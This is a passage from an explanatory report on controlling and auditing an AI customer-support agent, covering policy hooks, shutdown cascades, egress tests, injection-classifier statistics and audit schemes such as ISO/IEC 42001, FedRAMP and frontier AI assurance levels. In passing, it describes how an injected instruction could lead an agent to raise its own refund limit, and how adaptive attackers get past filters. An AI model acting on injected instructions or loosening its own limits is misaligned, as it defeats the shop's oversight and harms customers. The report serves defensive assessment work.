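Companies with several agents often have several sets of checks, each in a different program. A hook makes these checks uniform. It is a fixed point in the agent's runtime where other software can inspect an action before it happens and block it. If every tool call passes through the same hook, a security team can write one rule for all its agents, and an assessor can look for that rule in one place.

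Two recent projects, both abbreviated ACS, aim to standardise hooks. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard* defines how agent platforms expose hooks and how safety policies act through them. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* includes working software and centres on a policy file that the owner can move from one agent framework to another.

| | Agent Control Standard | Agent Control Specification |
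|---|---|---|
| Who maintains it | OWASP GenAI Security Project | Microsoft, as part of its Agent Governance Toolkit |
| What it specifies | How platforms expose hooks and enforce policies through them | A policy file, eight points for checks, the data a policy receives and the decisions it can return |
| Maturity | Launched in May 2026 and donated to OWASP by September. OWASP's announcement gives no version number | Public preview. Microsoft's example uses version 0.3.1-beta, and details may change before general release |
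| Support | OWASP's volunteers. WitnessAI, a sponsor of the OWASP project, has praised the standard | Endorsements from 11 companies, including IBM, KPMG and CrewAI |

The endorsements show commercial interest, but they don't show that either project reduces incidents. They are testimonials, and several come from companies that sell agent security or monitoring products.

Microsoft's eight points are the start and end of a session, the input, the output, and the moments before and after each model call and each tool call. At each point, the runtime sends a snapshot of the current state to the policy software, which can allow the action, allow it with a warning, deny it, escalate it to a person, or change the data, for instance by removing an address. If the policy software fails, the action is denied. The check before the tool call would escalate the coffee machine refund because it exceeds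 £100. The check after a tool call could inspect the error message from a hostile mail server before the model reads it.

Microsoft's policy software retains nothing from earlier calls that could affect later decisions, so each snapshot has to contain everything the policy needs. This makes decisions easy to reproduce, but the shop has to make sure the snapshots are complete. For example, a daily cap would stop the agent that could issue a thousand £99 refunds without approval only if the runtime included the day's running total in every snapshot. The cap is safer in the payment service, which has a record of what it has actually paid. OpenAI likewise advises owners to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit.

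The shop's runtime also has to enforce the decisions, because Microsoft's software only returns them. A supplier's statement that "our agent uses ACS" is therefore not enough to identify the control. The assessor needs to know which ACS and which version the agent uses, where the policies run, and whether any tool call can bypass them.

### Administration and shutdown

Whoever controls the admin console can switch off all of these controls, so it needs stronger protection than anything a customer can reach.

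A new installation of the console should have no remote access and no default password, so that a person has to open each route deliberately. The shop can make the console unreachable from the public internet, permit connections only from its own network or managed devices, and require a second proof of identity at login. An assessor can test whether the console is exposed by trying to reach the login page from outside the shop's network.

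Staff and the agent also need separate credentials. The agent's credential should give access to the refund and mail tools but never to the console. If the agent could change the policy, an injected instruction could make it raise its own limit and then request the refund, which the monitor would approve under the new rule. For the same reason, the policy files should be stored where the agent has no write permission. OWASP also lists a record of who changed a policy, when and why.

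When something goes wrong, the shop has to stop the agent and take away its authority. OpenAI treats these as separate operations. Stopping a task may leave a valid token with another service, and revoking a credential does not halt work already begun.

A complete shutdown of an agent stops the runtime, blocks new credentials, revokes old ones, and cancels queued actions and unused approvals. Suppose the payment service issues a token at 10:00 that lasts 15 minutes, and at 10:05 an employee notices strange refunds and stops the runtime. A thief who copied the token can still use it until 10:15, and refunds already in the payment service's queue may still go out. If the employee revokes the token but leaves the runtime working, the agent may request a new one. OWASP's inventory describes the shutdown as a cascade that also reaches MCP connections and memory stores, and lists a cascade that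 misses tools among the common mistakes.

The shop needs to test the cascade to know that it works. On a copy of the system with test payments, an employee could start several refunds, trigger the shutdown halfway through, and then try the old token against the payment service. The service should reject the token, and no further refund should appear. OWASP calls for a response time set in advance, so the test should also measure how long the shutdown takes. If the payment service can't revoke tokens early, the delay can last as long as a token's lifetime, so the shop may prefer two-minute tokens to 15-minute ones.

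A shutdown that stops everything can be so disruptive that employees hesitate to use it. OpenAI recommends revoking only as much authority as is needed to contain the problem, which here could mean disabling refunds while the agent continues to answer questions. It also advises owners to document who responds and what must happen before the agent resumes work, and to hold drills before giving an agent broad autonomy.

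### Delay, fatigue and blocked work

The monitor in Palumbo and colleagues' customer-service test added about 20% to the average running time, mostly because agents had to retry after it blocked them. Claude's airline tasks took 63.5 seconds with the monitor and 43.7 without it. The model's usage fees fell by an average of 3.3% because the researchers had removed a policy document of about 2,000 words from the prompt. Customers won't notice an extra 20 seconds when they're waiting for an email, but they might on a live telephone call.

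An employee can carefully review only a limited number of refunds. If the shop required approval for all 200 refunds a day, and a proper check took a minute, somebody would spend more than three hours a day on approvals. People who approve nearly everything they see tend to stop looking, and the approval step then adds delay without much protection. If only refunds above £100 needed approval, an employee would perhaps see ten a day and could examine each one. Smaller refunds would go out without review, which the shop can tolerate if it also caps their total. The shop can also check the approval log for early signs of fatigue, such as an employee approving 40 refunds in two minutes, which is too fast to read them.

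The rules may also block legitimate work, and a test can miss this if its harmless tasks are too easy. One of the policies in the injection test blocks email to outside recipients once the agent has read both untrusted text and sensitive data. Palumbo and colleagues reported no false alarms, but their harmless task sent a report to a colleague inside the organisation. In almost every case it handles, the support agent reads a stranger's email, looks up a customer's record and writes to an outside address, so the same policy would stop nearly all of its replies. The shop would do better with a narrower rule that allows replies only to the customer whose records the agent has read.

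OpenAI warns that people may turn to less governed alternatives when controls make legitimate work difficult. An employee whose valid refunds keep failing may start issuing them from a personal login, where none of the agent's controls apply. OpenAI advises that when the software blocks an action, operators should be able to see which boundary stopped it and what evidence would justify an exception. Each exception needs an owner and an end date, or the shop will accumulate permissions that nobody remembers granting.

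## How an assessor checks that a control exists and works

Suppose the shop's infrastructure lead says the support agent can send data to only three outside services. The network may behave differently from what the lead believes, so the assessor needs stronger evidence than the lead's word before relying on the control.

### The ladder of evidence

Evidence for a control comes in roughly five grades. The table applies them to the agent's egress allow-list.

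| Rung | What the assessor has | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The lead says the network blocks everything except three destinations | The lead may be mistaken |
| Documented | A written policy names the three destinations | Nobody may have applied the policy |
| Configured | The live firewall rules permit three destinations and deny the rest | Some traffic may avoid the firewall |
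| Tested once | A request to a fourth destination failed on Tuesday | Somebody may loosen the rules on Wednesday |
| Shown to operate over time | Six months of logs and change records show refusals and no unexplained changes | The logs may be incomplete |

Each of the published schemes discussed here separates some of these five levels, but none uses exactly these five. Auditors call the top level operating effectiveness, meaning evidence that a control worked in use over a period of time.

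A control can meet a higher level without meeting the lower ones, for example when a cloud provider's default setting blocks the attack. The control would pass a test today, but nobody at the organization would notice if the provider changed the setting.

Even the top rung doesn't show that the shop chose the right control. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* has assessors determine whether a control operates as intended and whether it produces the desired outcome. The allow-list could work as intended for a year while the agent used the mail company to email customers' addresses to strangers.

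### Examine, interview and test

The fifth revision of SP 800-53A (NIST, 2022), the companion to NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, gives assessors three methods. They examine something by reviewing or analysing it, interview the people involved about it, and test it by exercising it under set conditions and comparing what happens with what should happen. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts these methods for companies that hold sensitive US government data.

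The assessor can examine a policy, which supports the second rung, as well as live settings and months of audit records. Interviews mostly produce statements, but the assessor can use them to decide where to look.

The standard describes the assessment effort by its depth (how rigorous the work is) and coverage (how much of the system it includes). *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, a set of notes on the standard, gives three grades for each: basic, focused and comprehensive. Ross and Pillitteri set no minimum number of documents or interviews, so two assessors can do very different amounts of work and report the same finding. A reader needs to know the depth and coverage as well as the result.

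Each finding is either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". "Other than satisfied" may mean that the control has a fault, or only that the assessor lacked the information to decide. The assessor should report which, because the shop would change its network to fix a fault but find a file to supply missing information. NIST's announcement of the draft revision, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), warned that control assessments are not about checklists or simple pass/fail results.

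### Separate checks in the HITRUST scheme

HITRUST, which runs a security certification scheme, separates the levels more explicitly. One of its AI requirements is that an organisation perform security assessments, such as red-teaming, at least once a year and before it deploys a new model or new or significantly modified infrastructure. The organisation must also address the risks it finds.

The assessor checks five things about this requirement:

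- **Policy:** whether the organisation has a policy that covers each part of the requirement.
- **Procedure:** whether staff have a defined way to carry out each part.
- **Implemented:** whether a sample of past security reports shows that they did.
- **Measured:** whether the organisation measures how well the work is going.
- **Managed:** whether it has a process for treating the problems it finds, and how often it uses that process.

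Suppose the shop has a thorough policy and tests its agent every January, but moved it to a new cloud platform last May without testing it. It would do well on policy but fall short on implementation for one of the requirement's four parts. A single grade for "AI security testing" could hide that gap. HITRUST also lets assessors consider undocumented policies and procedures, as its scoring rubric defines them, so an organisation without a written policy does not automatically score zero on policy.

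### Auditing guidelines for the AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) cover egress controls under AIS-13, the AI Controls Matrix's control on sandboxing. The auditor first questions the people responsible and reads their policies, then reviews the technical implementation, including network restrictions. The auditor then obtains an inventory of AI tools and plug-ins, checks that it is complete, and inspects evidence for a sample chosen by risk.

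A sample can only represent the inventory it is drawn from, so the auditor needs to check the inventory too, a step that is easy to skip. If the shop's inventory omits the program that opens customers' photographs, no sample will include that program. The Alliance has the auditor compare the inventory with product documentation, security reports and data-flow diagrams that mark the trust boundaries.

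To assess the strength of the sandbox itself, the auditor reviews reports of penetration tests and escape attempts. The AIS-13 steps do not include an escape attempt by the auditor, so the finding depends on the quality of someone else's test. An assessor using NIST's test method would make at least one attempt.

Under AIS-11, which covers boundaries for agents, the auditor requests a list of each agent's role, the interfaces it may call and the actions it may take. The auditor then checks that technical measures enforce the list and looks in the logs for unauthorised actions. The auditor also reviews "prompt hardening", but this is much weaker evidence, as is any rule in a prompt.

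### Checking the egress allow-list

NIST is still developing its overlays for AI, so the shop's assessor has to adapt a procedure for ordinary networks. Under Ross and Pillitteri's procedure 03.13.06, the assessor checks whether the network denies traffic by default and whether it allows traffic only by exception. The underlying control applies to both inbound and outbound traffic, according to myctrl.tools, a website that reproduces NIST's controls.

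The assessor starts with the document that lists approved destinations. It should name the payment service, the mail company and the model provider, with a reason and an approver for each. Any outbound arrow on the data-flow diagram without an entry in the document needs an explanation.

The assessor next interviews the engineer who maintains the rules and, separately, a developer who works on the agent's runtime. The assessor asks the engineer what happened the last time somebody needed a new destination, and asks the developer how the runtime downloads software updates. These questions are more useful than "Do you deny by default?", which people tend to answer with a yes. If the developer describes downloads from a site that isn't among the three, then the policy, the firewall or the developer's account is wrong.

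The assessor then examines the live firewall rules, preferably by watching the engineer export them. The last rule should deny whatever the earlier ones did not permit. An entry that permits a cloud company's whole address range is a serious fault, because an attacker can rent a server in that range. The parent control, SC-7, requires connections to outside networks to go only through managed interfaces. Its text is in *System and Communications Protection* from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services. The assessor therefore has to confirm that every machine and container where the agent's code runs sends its traffic through this firewall.

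The assessor tests the firewall by trying to send harmless text from the runtime's own environment to a server the assessor controls. They should first check that an unrestricted machine can reach the server, because the request would also fail if the server were off. The runtime's request should then fail, the server's log should have no record of it, and the shop's log should record the refusal. A request to the payment service should still succeed, which rules out a general network outage as the cause of the failure.

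The assessor should repeat the test by other routes, such as a numeric address instead of a domain name, the cloud metadata service, and a domain name lookup, which can itself carry data to whoever runs that domain. Because the firewall applies a fixed rule, trying four routes once each is more informative than trying one route 60 times.

The assessor compares the firewall's change history with the shop's approval records to see whether the control worked over time. The assessor starts with the change history because an unapproved change leaves no approval record. Suppose the history shows nine changes in six months and the shop has approvals for eight. The unapproved change opened access to a file-sharing site for two days in March while staff moved some data. The control did not work during those two days, even though today's rules are correct and a test today would pass.

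### A scale from 0 to 3

An assessor may want to record how strong a control is, as well as whether it satisfies a requirement. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026; not the Huang who created MAESTRO) scores 62 controls from 0 to 3, with a rubric for each control that describes what earns each score. One control covers diagnostic features that let engineers see inside a running system. For the shop, one such feature could be a debug mode that displays everything the model receives.

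| Score | What the rubric describes | What it could mean at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No restriction | Anyone who can open the admin console can turn on debug mode |
| 1 | A document exists, but nothing enforces it | The policy reserves debug mode for engineers, but the console offers it to everyone |
| 2 | Restriction by role or environment | Only engineers' accounts can turn it on |
| 3 | Signature, approval and audit in a closed loop | An engineer signs a request, a colleague approves it, and somebody reviews how the engineer used it |

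These scores partly follow the ladder of evidence, since a working restriction earns more than a document. Scores for other controls measure how elaborate the design is. For request rate limits, a fixed limit earns 1, a separate limit for each tenant earns 2, and a limit that adapts to conditions earns 3. An untested adaptive limit could therefore score higher than a fixed limit that has worked for years.

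Software then applies fixed rules to the scores to rate how feasible each known attack technique would be. Huang and colleagues checked these rules with a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, and it found none in 302 checks. For example, strengthening a control does not make an attack look easier under any combination of scores. These checks show that the calculation is consistent, but not that a control with a score of 2 would stop an attacker.

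The researchers also applied the framework to five open-source AI projects. They scored only 15 of the 62 controls, because public code repositories rarely contain evidence for the rest, and gave a 0 wherever evidence was missing. The evidence they did find was often thin. For access control, the assessor had only a project's introductory file, security notes and documentation, which support the "documented" rung at best.

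A second assessor scored two of the projects independently. Of 30 pairs of scores, 18 matched exactly (60%) and 29 were within one level. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.41, and 0.73 in a version that penalises near misses only lightly. The researchers call this moderate to substantial agreement.

The raw scores look less reassuring, because in nine of the 18 matches both assessors gave a 0. In the 21 cases where at least one of them found some evidence, they agreed only nine times. Many disagreements were about practices that a document described but that no file showed anyone enforcing. On one project's vulnerability scanning, one assessor gave a 0 and the other a 2. The framework is "deterministic" only once people have agreed on the scores, and the assessors had the most trouble agreeing on whether a practice was configured or only documented.

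In the last experiment, the researchers added two real controls, a software inventory generator and an automated code scan, to copies of two projects. The scores rose, and in each project the rating of one of 54 attack techniques improved. The code scan earned a 3, a score that requires it to block faulty code from being merged, but the evidence listed for it is the file that sets up the scan. On GitHub, a setting outside that file normally determines whether a failed scan blocks a merge.

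Huang and colleagues did not attack any of the projects or compare scores with past incidents. The rubric is a useful way to make assessors explain their judgements, but nobody has yet shown that systems with higher scores are harder to break into.

### How many attacks to try on a probabilistic control

An assessor can learn a lot about a firewall rule from one refused request, but very little about an injection classifier. Testing the classifier takes many trials, and if it blocks every attack, the assessor can use simple arithmetic to work out how strong that evidence is.

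Suppose the assessor sends 60 attacks and none succeeds. If every attack has the same probability *p* of success, and no result affects another, the probability that all 60 fail is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

If the true success rate were higher than that, a test with no successes would occur less than one time in 20. When there are no successes, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

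| Independent trials with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | About 5% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

A single success among the 60 would raise the bound from about 5% to about 8%.

Attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An assessor who sends 100 attacks therefore has about a 37% chance of missing the weakness. Even if 300 test attacks all fail, the filter could still be weak enough that an attacker would probably get through within 100 emails.

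All these figures assume independent trials, and assessors can break that assumption by accident. Suppose the 60 trials consist of six attacks sent ten times each. If each attack either always works or never does, the assessor effectively has six observations instead of 60, and the upper bound is about 39%.

An adaptive attacker's attempts are not independent, because the attacker learns from each failure and becomes more likely to succeed on later attempts. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure raises the chance of the next by one percentage point. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 43%, compared with about 10% for independent attempts at 1%. The one-point increase is invented, but CAISI's tests, described earlier, showed that attacks succeed much more often once somebody adapts them to the target.

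The upper bound therefore applies only to attacks like those the assessor sent, and is too optimistic for an attacker who can find better ones. Huang and colleagues' framework has a similar limit because it assumes attackers can try repeatedly but does not model how they adapt.

The assessor should report the number of distinct attacks as well as the number of trials, and say whether the testers could revise an attack that failed. A period of adaptive testing is a useful addition to the percentages because it is closer to a real attack, even when it gives no success rate. For example, the assessor might report that "a skilled tester who saw every reply found no way past the filter in two days."

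### What the owner has to provide

An assessor can do little of this without the owner's help. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors ask for samples such as prompt templates, bills of materials, deployment scripts, security test reports and completed threat models. For the support agent, the list would look roughly like this:

| What the shop provides | What the assessor uses it for | What often goes wrong |
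|---|---|---|
| Data-flow diagram and component list | Finding the boundaries and checking that samples are complete | They describe last year's system |
| System message, prompt templates and tool definitions | Seeing what the model receives and which tools it can call | They come from a design folder instead of the running system |
| Exported network rules, permissions and filter thresholds | Confirming what staff have configured | A screenshot leaves out the rule that matters |
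| Logs and change histories | Checking how controls operated over time | The shop deletes logs after 30 days |
| Earlier test reports and records of fixes | Seeing which faults the shop knew about and whether it fixed them | The shop provides only a summary |
| Names of the people who run each control | Interviews | One manager answers for everyone |
| A test environment | Attacking the agent without harming customers | It differs from production |

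A test environment needs invented customers and simulated payments, but everything that affects the result should match production. This includes the model version, the system message, the tool definitions, the filter's threshold and the network rules. If the test copy runs last month's model, 300 clean trials don't show how the current model behaves. The assessor can compare hashes of the prompts and settings in the two environments and list any differences in the report.

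Network rules are especially likely to differ between the test copy and production, because developers often loosen them in the test copy to make their work easier. With the shop's permission, the assessor should send the harmless forbidden request from production as well. The injection trials can stay in the test copy, since a successful one in production might issue a real refund.

The logs contain customers' emails, so the shop can remove names and message text before giving them to the assessor. It should keep the times, tool names, destinations and decisions, because the assessor needs them to match a refused request to the rule that refused it.

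### When the owner does the checking

The shop may do all of these checks itself. Ross and Pillitteri allow assessments by developers, system owners and an organisation's own security staff, as well as by outsiders. Employees know the system, can get access to production without weeks of negotiation, and can repeat a test the same afternoon they fix a fault.

But employees also share the assumptions behind the system. An engineer who forgot about domain-name lookups when writing the firewall rules will probably forget them again when testing. Employees may also have a reason to want a particular result, especially if a customer is waiting for the report. And an assessor working alone won't discover when a colleague using the same rubric would have given a different score.

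The shop can reduce these problems by having somebody from another team run the tests and by scoring difficult controls twice. It could also follow Huang and colleagues, who had their two assessors inspect disputed evidence again and kept the lower score if the evidence was still ambiguous.

It should also keep the raw evidence for each finding. For the allow-list, this is the exported rules, the exact request, the time, and the logs from both ends. An outside assessor can then repeat the test in a few minutes. With only a spreadsheet entry of "egress control: pass", the assessor would have to start again from the infrastructure lead's statement.

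## When assessment schemes accept a system for external review

Some schemes include a formal review of the owner's readiness before the main assessment starts, while others leave that judgment to the owner and the assessor. None of the schemes described here requires a named control at every trust boundary, though several include checks for parts of that requirement.

### The two-stage ISO audit

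Suppose a large customer asks the shop for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The certificate would cover how the shop manages its AI, including its policies, risk assessments and reviews, but not whether the support agent resists attack.

Two other standards govern how the certification body runs the audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers management systems of every kind, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI. NABCB, India's accreditation board, reproduces clauses from both in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist it uses to review certification bodies.

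The certification body first reviews the application, which must state the scope the applicant wants, any outsourced processes that affect conformity, and any consultant who helped. The body checks that it has enough information to plan the audit and enough expertise to carry it out. It then accepts or declines the application, and must explain a refusal. It may refuse only because it lacks auditors who understand language models.

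The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors obtain the documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires and study how the organization has designed its management system, including its risk assessment and AI policy. They also judge whether the organization is ready for stage 2 and write a report. The certification body must review this report before deciding whether to proceed to stage 2, in which the auditors examine whether the organization follows its own policies and whether the management system is effective.

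ISO/IEC 42006 comes closest to addressing trust boundaries in its scope rules, which require the certification body to ensure that the client's risk assessment covers interfaces with services not entirely within the certified scope. For the shop, these services would include the mail company's server and the rented model. If the risk assessment omits the mail company, the auditors have good reason to raise this in stage 1. However, the rule requires only that the shop has considered the interface, not that it has a working control there.

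A gap found in stage 1 need not end the audit. The auditors tell the client about any concern that could become a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement) in stage 2. The certification body must then allow for the time the client needs to resolve it. It can also postpone or cancel stage 2, and it must consider repeating stage 1 if the management system changes significantly. European Accreditation's *Question 49.3 ISO/IEC 17021-1 cl. 9.3.1.2.4* (2025) sets no maximum interval between the stages and leaves the certification body to justify treating the stage 1 result as still valid.

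Going into stage 2 unprepared can be expensive. If the auditors find a major nonconformity and the certification body cannot verify the correction within six months of the last day of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2 before recommending certification.

ISO/IEC 42006 allows a certification body to do some work before the audit, but only to determine the scope and the client's readiness. The body may not give company-specific advice, recommend solutions or carry out the client's internal audits. If the client learns in stage 1 that its risk assessment is incomplete, it has to work out the remedy itself or hire somebody else.

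According to CertBetter's trade article *8 Things to Do Before an ISO Stage 1 Readiness Audit*, auditors expect a company to have completed at least one internal audit before stage 1. An internal audit would be a cheap way for the shop to notice that the risk assessment omits the mail company.

### FedRAMP's readiness report

FedRAMP, the US cloud programme, used to examine a system's technology before the full assessment. Until July 2026, if the shop's mail company wanted to sell its service to federal agencies, it could first apply for the "FedRAMP Ready" designation. FedRAMP's *Preparation* describes this step as optional but highly recommended, and as focused more on technical capabilities than on documents. The company did not need a finished security plan.

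FedRAMP required a working system. NCC Group's *Are you FedRAMP Ready*, which gives an assessor's advice, recommends running the system in production for 30 days before any assessment so that the company can deal with early faults.

An independent assessor that FedRAMP recognised then wrote a readiness assessment report. FedRAMP's template for high-impact systems told the assessor to submit the report only if three conditions held:

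- The assessor had fully validated the system's boundary and data-flow diagrams.
- The company had implemented all of a small set of federal mandates.
- There were no major gaps between the company's technical controls and FedRAMP's requirements.

The boundary diagram had to show a red border around every component the authorisation would cover, all entry and exit points, connections to outside services, and how administrators and customers logged in. Assessors could start from the company's own diagram but had to validate it as if they had drawn it themselves, using network scans as well as interviews. FedRAMP estimated the whole readiness assessment would take two to four weeks for a straightforward, mid-size system. Schellman, an assessment firm, says the version for moderate-impact systems covered about a third of the controls in the full assessment.

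FedRAMP's authorisation boundary encloses everything that the government's approval will cover, and trust boundaries can run through it. For example, the mail company's MCP server and message archive could both sit inside the red border, even though an attacker who compromises the server should not be able to read the whole archive. The assessor could find these internal trust boundaries because the data-flow diagrams had to show flows inside the border as well as across it. But the template grouped most of its questions about controls by topic, such as encryption or incident response, so the assessor would still have had to match the answers to the trust boundaries.

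FedRAMP's director made the final decision. A company had to implement every federal mandate to become Ready, and according to the template, FedRAMP would waive none of them. However, FedRAMP's *3PAO Readiness Assessment Report Guide* lists exceptions for widespread events, such as a 2022 transition to a revised cryptography standard. A company that did not meet the other listed requirements was unlikely to be authorised. An inaccurate boundary diagram could be grounds for removing the company from the process.

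### SOC 2 and FedRAMP's new entry class

FedRAMP now admits newcomers based on assessments from other schemes, the best known of which is SOC 2. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, related matters such as privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked effectively over a period, usually several months to a year.

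The accounting firm decides whether to take on the work. It needs the company's management to describe the system, accept responsibility for the controls and provide access to the evidence. A company that has just set up its controls has no history for a Type 2 report to cover, so many companies begin with Type 1. Many also pay for a readiness assessment first, though this is not required. The firm can still issue a report if the controls are weak, but its opinion may be qualified or adverse, and the company's customers may ask to see it.

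FedRAMP stopped accepting applications for Ready status on July 28, 2026, according to its *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026*. Newcomers now apply for Class A, the lowest of four classes in a new process called 20x. They must have completed an accepted outside assessment within the past 12 months. A SOC 2 Type 2 report qualifies, as does an assessment under GovRAMP, a similar programme for state and local governments. Recent FedRAMP readiness reports also still qualify.

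An applicant that relies on SOC 2 must supply the full report, proof of the audit engagement and an estimated schedule for the next report. These requirements do not include a boundary diagram that an assessor has validated for FedRAMP, although Class A has other rules. The new entry condition saves a company from paying for two similar assessments, but FedRAMP now depends on how well the accountants defined the system and chose what to examine.

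Class A is meant to be temporary. Once a provider has a federal customer, it has 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher, according to FedRAMP (2026). An earlier FedRAMP notice gave Class A holders two years to obtain a higher class.

Under the new process, independent assessors no longer make an overall recommendation when FedRAMP itself certifies a service, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. They verify every applicable rule, give their findings to the provider to keep in its own record, and explain them to FedRAMP. Agencies that sponsor a provider under the older process, Rev5, still rely on the assessor's recommendation in most cases. FedRAMP will accept new Rev5 applications until June 11, 2027.

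The new rules also forbid assessors from enforcing "ghost rules", which are requirements not written down on FedRAMP's website. An assessor can still look for problems by checking for missing controls at trust boundaries, but would have to cite a written requirement for each problem, not just the general principle that every trust boundary needs a named control.

### Self-assessment and verification lists

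STAR for AI, a programme from the Cloud Security Alliance, builds on the AI Controls Matrix. At its first level, a company answers the matrix's questionnaire about itself and publishes the answers. A completed questionnaire is enough to enter, and no outside auditor has to judge whether the company is ready. The second level adds outside assurance, usually based on ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so auditors judge readiness during the two-stage certification audit. A company that fails that audit can still publish a self-assessment, so a customer told that a supplier "has STAR for AI" needs to ask which level.

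OWASP's AISVS has no step for admitting a system to external review. The owner chooses one of three levels based on the system's risk, and that level determines which requirements to verify. OWASP recommends using the standard as a framework for penetration tests and audits, but its project page lists no score a system must reach before undergoing one.

This still helps the owner prepare. If the shop and a tester agree on Level 2, both know what the tester will check, and the shop can go through the list first. For each requirement, OWASP's accompanying wiki gives the attacks it defends against, steps for checking it, and known gaps in the available tools. If the shop doesn't know which of its components a requirement applies to, the tester will spend the first days finding out.

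### How testers define readiness

HackerOne's *Security for AI* advertises a playbook with four readiness levels, from a baseline to continuous validation. The owner scores each system on exposure, safety impact, existing security and likelihood of attack. The score determines the system's level and the tests that suit it.

In this playbook, "ready" mainly means ready to ship, and testing is one way to prove it. The ISO audit reverses that order, because the client has to be ready before the main examination begins. The playbook's levels can help an owner decide how much to test a system. But HackerOne sells all three kinds of testing that the playbook helps owners choose between (penetration tests, AI red-teaming and bug bounty programmes), so the levels are one vendor's proposal rather than a neutral threshold.

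In *AI pentest scoping playbook*, Devansh asks the narrower question of whether an owner understands the system well enough to define a penetration test. He lists almost 90 questions about the model, data, tools, infrastructure and legal position. An owner is ready to define the test once they can answer all of them.

The questions are useful, but the all-or-nothing rule is too strict. One question is where the model's training data came from, and a shop that rents its model may be unable to find out. Devansh himself says that a company using another firm's model should still test its own integration. The shop could record "unknown, belongs to the model provider" and leave the training data out of scope. Not knowing which tools the agent can call would be much more serious, because the shop controls those tools and a tester needs to know about them.

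Devansh also wants a scope document of 10 to 20 pages. It should list every testable component with its owner and version, show where data crosses trust boundaries, and define a "passing" result. Testing should begin only after named people have authorised it in writing. His proposal is closer to the working rule than most of the formal schemes are, since it requires the boundaries and an owner for each component. He presents it as his personal view, and no standard requires it before testing.

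### The four AI Assurance Levels

The companies that build the most capable AI models keep secret much of what an auditor would need to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of these companies. The levels grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

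| Level | Duration and access | Method | Example of a permitted conclusion | Do the methods exist? (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. The auditor can query several versions of a model and see some internal documents | Tests for dangerous capabilities, limited red-teaming, interviews with key staff | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Yes, and early pilots have taken place |
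| AAL-2, moderate | At least months. Partial access to the inner workings of key systems, log samples and staff across departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests, extensive red-teaming, checking that the tested model is the deployed one | The company followed its release procedure for this deployment | Expected by early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as the company makes them | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Not yet. Possibly early 2027 |
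| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Access extends to hardware and tamper-evident records | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware itself | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Not yet. Possibly late 2027 |

In the last column, "readiness" refers to the auditors' methods, unlike in the other schemes. A developer could therefore open all its records and buildings and still be unable to obtain an AAL-4 audit. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing. Both of the possible dates they give depend on significant investment beginning soon.

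Audits at the two lower levels can detect mistakes and carelessness but are much less likely to detect fraud. At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

A correct finding can also mislead if readers apply it to the whole company. In one of the paper's examples, a developer protects its public interface with login checks, rate limits and abuse monitoring but leaves the storage for its model weights comparatively exposed. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the public product's safeguards. An audit of the public product might find every control working and miss the weakest boundary. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors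 to examine the whole company, in more depth at higher levels.

The main condition for accepting a system is that the auditor has access. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the paper says the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. This is harsher than the ISO rule, under which an unprepared client may face only a delay, but it makes sense when the company has a motive to hide something.

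Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The shop is unlikely to buy either for its support agent, but its model provider might, and the shop could then use the level to judge how far to rely on the result. Some of the authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could benefit from more demand for audits.

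### Audits on a date set by law

Under a voluntary scheme, an unprepared owner can usually delay the review, but a law may remove that choice. Illinois, for example, will require annual audits of frontier developers from 2028, whether or not their controls are in order. A readiness assessment can't postpone such an audit, but it can give the developer time to fix faults the auditor would otherwise find.

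Auditors may not be ready either. If the methods for AAL-3 still do not exist in 2028, auditors will only be able to support the more modest conclusions of the lower levels, even if the law requires audits.

FedRAMP's new rules become mandatory for all participants on January 1, 2027, and providers that already hold a certification must follow them to keep it.

### Minimum preconditions

The table separates preconditions that a written text imposes from those that are only good practice. Its example of certification is an ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

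| Assessment | Precondition | Required by a text, or practice? |
|---|---|---|
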